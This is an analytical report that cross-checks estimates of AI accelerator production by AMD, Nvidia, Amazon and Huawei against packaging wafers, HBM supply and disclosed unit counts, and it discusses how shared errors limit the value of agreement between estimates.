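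- **Other unsold chips.** At Epoch AI's central share of 40%, Instinct made up $1 billion of AMD's finished goods in March 2026. At an illustrative cost of $7,000 each, that is about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's timing assumptions put the packaging of about 120,000 of them in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages sold | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Packages made, after the adjustments | 535,000 | 550,000 |
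| From wafers, at 12 per wafer | 524,000–570,000 | 605,000–640,000 |
| From wafers, at 16 per wafer | 698,000–760,000 | 807,000–854,000 |

The wafer rows use a 97% yield, the middle of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S, and run from JPMorgan's estimate to Epoch AI's.

At 12 packages per wafer, the wafer-based and revenue-based chip counts agree for 2024, and the wafer-based count is 10–16% higher for 2025. At 16 per wafer, it is 30–42% higher for 2024 and 47–55% higher for 2025. The close match between JPMorgan and Epoch AI on wafers therefore doesn't prove that the chip count for AMD is right.

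### What could explain the difference

AMD may have charged less than the prices used here. Visible Alpha's average price for the second quarter of 2026, a year after the MI350 series launched, is $18,561, which is below Epoch AI's lowest price for the MI350X. If AMD had sold the MI350 series at that average in 2025, the same revenue would represent about 50,000 more chips. Visible Alpha's average may include older and cheaper models, so 50,000 is probably close to the most that lower MI350 prices could add to the count.

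Unsold stock could also be larger. If Instinct's share of inventory were 70%, the top of Epoch AI's range, the 2025 count would rise by another 95,000 packages. Combining the lowest prices with the largest stock raises the revenue-based count to about 630,000 for 2024 and 765,000 for 2025. JPMorgan's wafer figures, at 16 packages per wafer, would still imply 11% more packages for 2024 and 5% more for 2025.

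JPMorgan may have counted capacity that AMD reserved but did not use, which would be unsurprising in a year of weak MI325X demand. Its total might also include wafers for other AMD products. Neither possibility can explain the gap with Epoch AI's wafer figure, which covers only Instinct chips that Epoch AI believes AMD made. That gap must come from different assumptions about prices, product mix, inventory or packages per wafer.

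Fewer packages per wafer is the simplest explanation, because 10 to 12 would reconcile the wafer and revenue estimates for both years. But AMD's interposers would then have to take up more of the wafer than the CoWoS-S size limit suggests. Until AMD or TSMC gives a number, the revenue-based range is the better guide to how many accelerators AMD sold. The wafer estimates allow for the number packaged to be larger.

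### The third quarter of 2026

AMD's data-center revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that server sales to both cloud and enterprise customers more than doubled. This growth rate gives an upper limit for Instinct:

Instinct revenue < $8.5 billion − 2 × server revenue a year earlier

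The midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate for Instinct in the third quarter of 2025 implies server revenue of about $2.3 billion that quarter. Doubling that figure for 2026 leaves at most $3.9 billion for Instinct. An error of $350 million in the 2025 split would shift this limit by $700 million, so across Epoch AI's full range the limit runs from $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion.

Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that on the same earnings call, AMD expected data-center AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. This narrows the estimate slightly, because it implies that AI revenue was still less than half of the segment's total in the third quarter, or below about $4.25 billion. AI revenue was also a record that quarter, so it should have exceeded Visible Alpha's $2.8 billion for the second quarter. A range of $2.8 billion to $3.9 billion is reasonable, and at the second-quarter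 price it corresponds to 150,000 to 210,000 accelerators.

That price was already going out of date. During the quarter, AMD began shipping the MI455X, part of its MI450 generation, in volume. Customers including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI started running their first Helios racks, which combine MI455Xs with AMD's new Venice CPUs and networking equipment. $1 billion of revenue represents 54,000 accelerators at $18,561 each, but 25,000 at an illustrative $40,000 for a newer chip.

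Helios also makes the revenue split harder to interpret. If AMD records whole racks as AI revenue, that revenue will include Venice CPUs and network parts, so dividing it by the price of an MI455X alone would overestimate the number of accelerators. If AMD records the CPUs as server revenue, the analyst needs a lower price per accelerator that excludes the CPUs.

The launch is also large enough to affect the timing. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. If its other businesses stay at their third-quarter level of $4.8 billion, data centers will bring in about $12.2 billion, and more than half, over $6.1 billion, should be AI revenue. With an eight-week lag, about 62% of the accelerators sold in the fourth quarter entered packaging in the third. Comparing third-quarter wafers with third-quarter sales would therefore make AMD appear to produce far more than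 it could sell.

AMD's inventory grew from $8.0 billion in March to $11.5 billion after the third quarter, mainly because the company was preparing for data-center sales. Some of that increase was for CPUs, so treating all of it as accelerators would make the count too high.

### CPUs on AMD's CoWoS wafers

AMD's wafers are also becoming a less direct measure of its accelerator output. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted that demand for processors to run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Su described the same demand on the November earnings call, saying that cloud providers had added many EPYC CPUs for agents.

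If even a small share of AMD's CPUs used CoWoS, they would distort the count. Visible Alpha's revenue and price figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that AMD sold about 2.5 million server CPUs. If one in ten used CoWoS, with 30 CPUs on each wafer, AMD would need about 8,400 wafers per quarter for them, or 34,000 per year. That is about 60% of Epoch AI's estimate for all of AMD's accelerators in 2025.

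If a share *c* of AMD's wafers carries CPUs, treating all of them as accelerator wafers overstates the count by:

overstatement = *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If CPUs use 30% of the wafers, the error is 43%, up from 11% in the earlier example, where they used 10%. Both error figures are illustrative. The actual error can't be calculated from EPYC sales growth, because a CPU uses CoWoS capacity only if that model needs it. AMD expects server revenue to double in 2027 and AI revenue to grow even faster, so the share of wafers used for CPUs could change from quarter to quarter.

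Wafer estimates from different forecasters will also become harder to compare. Epoch AI bases its AMD figure on Instinct chips, while an estimate of everything TSMC packages for AMD would include CPUs. The two could differ by tens of thousands of wafers and both be correct. In 2024 and 2025, JPMorgan's totals were slightly lower than Epoch AI's, which suggests that CPUs used little of AMD's CoWoS capacity in those years.

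Nvidia could make more accelerators even if its share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity falls as predicted. If that capacity grows by 60% in 2027 and Nvidia's share falls from 60% to 55%, Nvidia will get 47% more wafers.

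## Checking the count against memory supply and disclosed unit numbers

For both Nvidia and AMD, estimates of packaging wafers imply more accelerators than revenue does. Memory supply is another check on the counts. Each of these accelerators needs HBM, and nearly all HBM comes from three companies, so a count that requires more HBM than they supplied must be too high. Unit numbers are a more direct test, but companies seldom disclose them.

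### A ceiling on the number of chips

A chip count passes the memory check if:

chips × HBM per chip ÷ packaging yield ≤ HBM produced + stock at the start − stock at the end

Dividing by the yield allows for memory lost in failed packages. Stock includes memory held by both its makers and the chip designers.

Suppose an analyst estimates that Nvidia made 1,000,000 B300s in a quarter. At 288 gigabytes each, they contain 288 million gigabytes of HBM. With a 95% packaging yield, Nvidia needed about 303 million gigabytes to make them. If memory makers delivered 320 million gigabytes for the B300 and Nvidia stored 30 million of that, only 290 million went into packages. That is enough for about 957,000 working chips, so the estimate is at least 4% too high. An analyst who ignored the stored memory would have accepted any count up to 1,056,000.

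The check can rule out a count but can't confirm one, since an estimate of 500,000 would also pass even if Nvidia had made 900,000. The calculation also has to use the memory capacity of the chip model being counted, because the same 303 million gigabytes would supply 1.5 million B200s at 192 gigabytes each.

### From gigabytes to dollars

Estimates of the HBM market are usually in dollars, so Epoch AI multiplies the gigabytes of HBM in each chip by a price for that generation of memory, then compares the result with the market total. Micron put that total at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025.

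Using the HBM market's dollar value adds a price error that a check in gigabytes wouldn't have. HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, according to Epoch AI, and the table shows how much the choice of price matters for a $35 billion market.

| Price per gigabyte | HBM in the market | B300s it could supply at a 95% yield |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3.5 billion gigabytes | 11.5 million |
| $15 | 2.3 billion gigabytes | 7.7 million |
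| $20 | 1.75 billion gigabytes | 5.8 million |

Epoch AI's error should be smaller than this range suggests, because it sets a separate price for each generation. But any remaining price error would change the result by about the same proportion. If its prices for Nvidia's memory were 10% too high, Nvidia's share of the market would be 63% instead of the estimated 69%.

Quarterly market totals are less reliable than annual ones. Epoch AI estimates them by dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's market share. If a maker earns $2 billion and has 20% of the market, the total is $10 billion. If its share is 22%, the total is $9.1 billion.

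### Shares of the 2025 market

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Its estimate of Nvidia's share is close to TrendForce's, which it quotes as a cross-check:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Others and unassigned | 10% | 5% |

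The match for Nvidia supports Epoch AI's count, but the AMD estimates differ by much more than they appear to. TrendForce's 3% share of a $35 billion market is about $1 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for roughly 240,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, but AMD sold about 420,000 that year. TrendForce's share therefore fits AMD's packaging wafers better than its revenue, unless AMD was also buying memory for later products.

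Nvidia's $24.3 billion also includes memory it had bought but not yet used, worth about $1.4 billion in January 2026. An analyst converting the total into chips should subtract that $1.4 billion first.

SK Hynix's accounts show that it earned 10.89 trillion won from a single customer in the first half of 2025, or $7.8 billion at about 1,400 won to the dollar. Industry insiders identified the customer as Nvidia, according to a Yonhap report relayed by TrendForce (2025). Epoch AI estimates the whole HBM market at $14.4 billion for those six months. TrendForce's projected 52.3% share would give SK Hynix $7.5 billion of that from all customers, less than it earned from this one customer.

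Nvidia may have bought other kinds of memory, or SK Hynix's share may have been higher than projected. Epoch AI's market total could also be too low. But even if only three quarters of the $7.8 billion was for HBM, Nvidia's purchases from SK Hynix alone would still have been about 40% of the market. That would be hard to reconcile with a low estimate of Nvidia's share.

### The unassigned memory of late 2024

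Epoch AI could attribute only 64% of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2024 to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The other 36% was worth about $2.65 billion. An analyst who assumed that these four designers used all the HBM would have overestimated their chip production by 56%.

Chinese stockpiling probably explains much of the unassigned memory. The US announced export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Epoch AI assumes 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which values the shipments at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or 51–63% of the unassigned amount.

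The assumption of 16 gigabytes per stack is reasonable. Patel and colleagues calculated that 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, or about eight each. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, which works out to about 16 per stack.

The dollar value of unassigned HBM is more informative than its 36% share. The four designers used roughly 64–68% of HBM throughout 2024, which left about a third unassigned. But the dollar value of that third rose from at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, and the unassigned amount then fell to $940 million in early 2025. A rush of purchases before the deadline would produce this pattern.

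Stockpiling doesn't account for all of the unassigned amount, which Epoch AI notes can also include other designers' purchases, stock held by suppliers and errors in its own estimates. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) names Meta and Huawei as growing buyers, and neither is among the four designers.

The four designers' estimated share of memory supply had reached 97% by the last quarter of 2025. Memory supply is most useful as a ceiling on the production count when so little is left over. However, the 97% figure could be too high because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end stock to that quarter.

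### Testing the 2026 wafer forecasts

Memory supply can help narrow the wide range of 2026 wafer forecasts for Nvidia. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM use to grow by more than 70% in 2026. If the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025 was priced at $13 to $15 per gigabyte, 70% growth would bring the 2026 total to between 4.0 billion and 4.6 billion gigabytes.

The table shows how much of this memory each estimate of Nvidia's output would need if every package had 288 gigabytes. The wafer rows use the earlier estimates of packages started, minus 5% for products other than accelerators.

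| Basis of the Nvidia estimate | HBM needed | Share of 2026 HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue: 6.4 million packages sold | 1.9 billion gigabytes | 42–49% |
| 595,000 wafers | 2.5 billion gigabytes | 54–63% |
| 710,000 wafers | 3.0 billion gigabytes | 65–75% |
| 825,000 wafers | 3.4 billion gigabytes | 75–87% |

The highest forecast looks doubtful because it requires Nvidia to take a larger share of HBM than in 2025, while TrendForce expected Google and Amazon to move quickly to HBM3e, the type Blackwell uses. The forecast of 710,000 wafers is possible, especially if low HBM prices in 2025 meant that more gigabytes were sold.

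The revenue-based count easily passes the memory-supply check, but it would mean that Nvidia's share of HBM had fallen sharply from 69%. Part of the difference could be memory that Nvidia bought early. If $5 billion of the increase in its inventory was HBM, that would be about 380 million gigabytes at $13 per gigabyte, or 8–10% of the year's supply. The rest may be because Nvidia packaged more chips than it sold, or because the revenue-based count is too low.

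Prices will be a much larger source of error in 2027. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that the average HBM price will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. An analyst who applied the old price to 2027 spending would overestimate the amount of memory by 122%.

Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race as custom chip demand*, expected the market to shift from HBM3e to HBM4 in the second half of 2026. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments in 2027, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, 288 gigabytes would cost $6,900 to $12,700, so the memory alone could cost more than the $7,000 used earlier for a complete Blackwell package. Estimates that convert inventory value into chip counts will also need a higher unit cost.

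### Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based this mainly on Project Rainier, the data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* had reported that Rainier had 500,000 of the chips and would have 1 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate about 714,000 chips at the Indiana site and 320,000 at the Mississippi site.

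To get from these sites to a total, Epoch AI had to estimate how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere:

total = chips at Rainier ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

It put Rainier at 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips at 60–90%, and called the second range a rough guess. With 1.03 million chips at Rainier, the high ends of both ranges give a total of 1.35 million chips and the low ends give 2.46 million. Epoch AI's current version of the model has a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

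On February 5, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, as its changelog records. Its original estimate had been 79% too high.

The biggest problem was probably estimating the total from Rainier's chip count. If Epoch AI's site estimates were right, Rainier had 74% of all Trainium2 chips, which requires both shares to be near the top of their ranges. The site estimates could also have been too high. Amazon's February announcement put Project Rainier at only "500,000+" chips, although the company often uses the name for the Indiana site alone.

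Amazon didn't define "landed", which could mean that the chips had arrived, that Amazon had installed them or that customers were using them. Converge Digest changed the word to "deployed" in its summary, removing the ambiguity without new evidence. Amazon also described Trainium2 as fully subscribed, which suggests that most of the chips were working. But a company can sell capacity before it is ready, and Amazon was later willing to store finished Nvidia racks in warehouses.

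The date and the rounding also make the count uncertain. On the earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. The announcement came five weeks after the end of 2025, so the figure may be too high for that date if it includes chips that arrived in January. If "landed" meant "working", the figure may be too low because it leaves out chips Amazon had received but was not yet using. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10% either way for the end of 2025.

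A packaging forecast had come much closer than the data-center estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025.

Morgan Stanley was forecasting production, so its forecast is better compared with the number of chips that entered packaging than with those deliveries. Assuming an eight-week lag and using Epoch AI's quarterly volumes, that number was about 1.2 million in 2025. The forecast was about 8% too low, which is still very good for a prediction made so early in the year.

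The result shows that packaging allocations can produce an accurate count, and Morgan Stanley couldn't have adjusted its forecast to fit a disclosure that came a year later. But the comparison covers only one product with one main buyer. Two errors could also have offset each other, for example if TSMC processed fewer wafers than planned but fitted more packages on each.

Morgan Stanley's other forecasts from that month were less accurate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* described a Morgan Stanley table listing 535,000 wafers for Nvidia. If these were packaging wafers, the forecast was 42% higher than Epoch AI's later estimate of 377,000.

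The bank also expected TSMC to make 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, but Amazon said the chip did not begin shipping until the start of 2026. TSMC could have packaged some in late 2025, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Even so, the 8% error for Trainium2 is not a safe assumption for every packaging forecast.

### Huawei's 200,000 or 800,000

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend accelerator production in 2025 differed by a factor of four. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, a US under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000", which presents his upper limit as an estimate.

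In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 chips, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C, and called the lower number significantly wrong. Their count included processor dies from both TSMC and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have meant only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through a shell company, in breach of export controls. SemiAnalysis calculated that these were enough for 800,000 of the one-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. All the Ascends it estimates were made in 2024 and 2025 would need only about 2 million dies. Huawei could therefore have reached 805,000 without any processor dies from China.

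Other evidence confirms that the chips had foreign parts. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a TechInsights analysis that found TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had made the 910C's critical components.

But the difference in scope doesn't fully settle the dispute. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than 200,000. Memory was the tighter limit, because they expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. A limit of 200,000 for 2025 is therefore consistent with their forecast if Kessler meant chips with Chinese memory as well as Chinese processors, but Kessler's quoted statement doesn't include that qualification.

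The larger total also passes the memory check. The 910C uses eight HBM stacks and the 910B uses four, so 805,000 Ascends need about 5.8 million stacks. Adding 2.2 million for the chips made in 2024 gives 8 million, well below the 13 million that Patel and colleagues estimated China had obtained. Both sides of this comparison come from SemiAnalysis, so it shows that the firm's figures are consistent, but not that they are correct.

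A later estimate from the research firm IDC better supports the total. IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is within 1% of the SemiAnalysis forecast.

IDC put shipments by Cambricon, another Chinese designer, at 116,000. Cambricon's annual report gave sales of 117,436 units of all kinds, of which Epoch AI estimates about 110,000 were AI accelerators. IDC's figure was therefore close, although IDC might have seen the annual report first.

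Cambricon also publishes the number of chips it makes, which shows how far production and sales can diverge. It made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold 39,000, then made 128,000 in 2025 and sold 117,000. Total production and sales over the two years differ by only about 2%, but an analyst who treated 2024 production as 2024 sales would have undercounted sales by 36%.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the same number that The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Epoch AI built its total from the memory available for each model, but half of that total, 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. The 950PR also appears to use ordinary memory instead of HBM, so a check based only on HBM would miss half of Huawei's output.

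### When agreement is evidence

A match between two estimates is useful only if a mistake in one would probably not appear in the other. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's packaging wafers in 2024 at 187,000, and JPMorgan estimated them at 192,000. Epoch AI worked back from revenue, but JPMorgan has not published its method. The match is good evidence for both estimates if JPMorgan relied on information from packaging suppliers, but they could share an error if JPMorgan, like Epoch AI, adjusted its wafer count to fit Nvidia's revenue.

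For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates 51,000 wafers for 2024 and 81,000 for 2025, while JPMorgan estimates 70,000 and 96,000. JPMorgan's figures may include wafers for Broadcom's other customers, but those customers seem too small to explain the whole gap.

Meta, Broadcom's other main customer for custom chips in 2024, spent about $987 million with the company that year, compared with Google's $7 billion to $7.5 billion. If Meta's share of wafers matched its share of spending, it would have used about 7,000, a little over a third of the 19,000-wafer difference. Most of the gap must come from other assumptions, such as the price of each chip or the number of packages per wafer.

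Another firm, Global Semi Research, estimated about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate. That makes JPMorgan's estimate look like the outlier, but only if the other two estimates didn't start from the same assumptions about prices and package sizes.

Some sources are used both to make an estimate and to check it. SemiWiki estimates that Google accounted for 13% of CoWoS demand in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's result. But Epoch AI calculated its percentage by dividing Google's wafers by a capacity total based partly on SemiWiki's figures, so an error in that total could make both percentages wrong in the same way.

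The revenue-based count for Nvidia has a similar weakness because it uses Epoch AI's chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, which is within the range of 5.6 million to 7.5 million calculated earlier for fiscal 2027. But if the prices are too high, both counts are too low.

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the same HBM4 price range as Sean's article, but both report the same TrendForce presentation in Seoul, so they count as one forecast.

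A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of additional estimates. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide about as much information as 1.8 independent estimates, and at a correlation of 0.8 they provide about as much as 1.2. Analysts rarely know the correlation, but they can trace each estimate back to its sources and count the different kinds of evidence behind the estimates.

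Errors that always run in the same direction are another warning sign. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer processor wafers were higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of 2025, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. These differences don't cancel out over the year, so Epoch AI's annual total is 8% higher. Epoch AI assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, and a price of about $21,600 would bring the annual totals into line. An assumed price that is too low could therefore explain why its estimates were higher in every quarter.

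### What a 90% range leaves out

Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations, each using a price, yield, product mix and other inputs drawn from ranges it had chosen. It says the 90% range excludes the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results. If the input ranges are reasonable, the 90% range shows how much the uncertain inputs could change the answer.

The simulation can't reveal a mistake that is present in every calculation. If an analyst counted dies as packages, all 10,000 results would be twice the correct number, and the range could still be narrow. Running a million calculations would make the ends of the range more stable but wouldn't correct the unit. The coding error that gave Epoch AI's Nvidia model the wrong prices was a mistake of this type.

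The input ranges also depend partly on judgment. Epoch AI calls its price range for the GB200 "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one, so the 90% chance that prices fall within it is not a measured figure.

The simulation also has to account for how errors are related. Suppose Nvidia sells 500,000 GB200s and 500,000 GB300s, and each count could be wrong by 15%. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the total is about 11%. If both prices come from the same source and are too high or too low together, it stays at 15%. Epoch AI assumed no correlation between the GB200's price and the extra cost of the GB300, which may make its GB300 range too narrow.

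Changing an assumption about chip generations can affect estimated computing power much more than the chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model of Google's production after experts said that Google switched between generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their total computing power by 36%.

In about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the whole market supplied. Those results can't be right unless the designers drew on stock from earlier years or the market total is too low. An analyst could discard them, which would lower the top of the range for chips. If a much larger share of simulations exceeded the HBM supply, it would be better to look for a mistake in the model.
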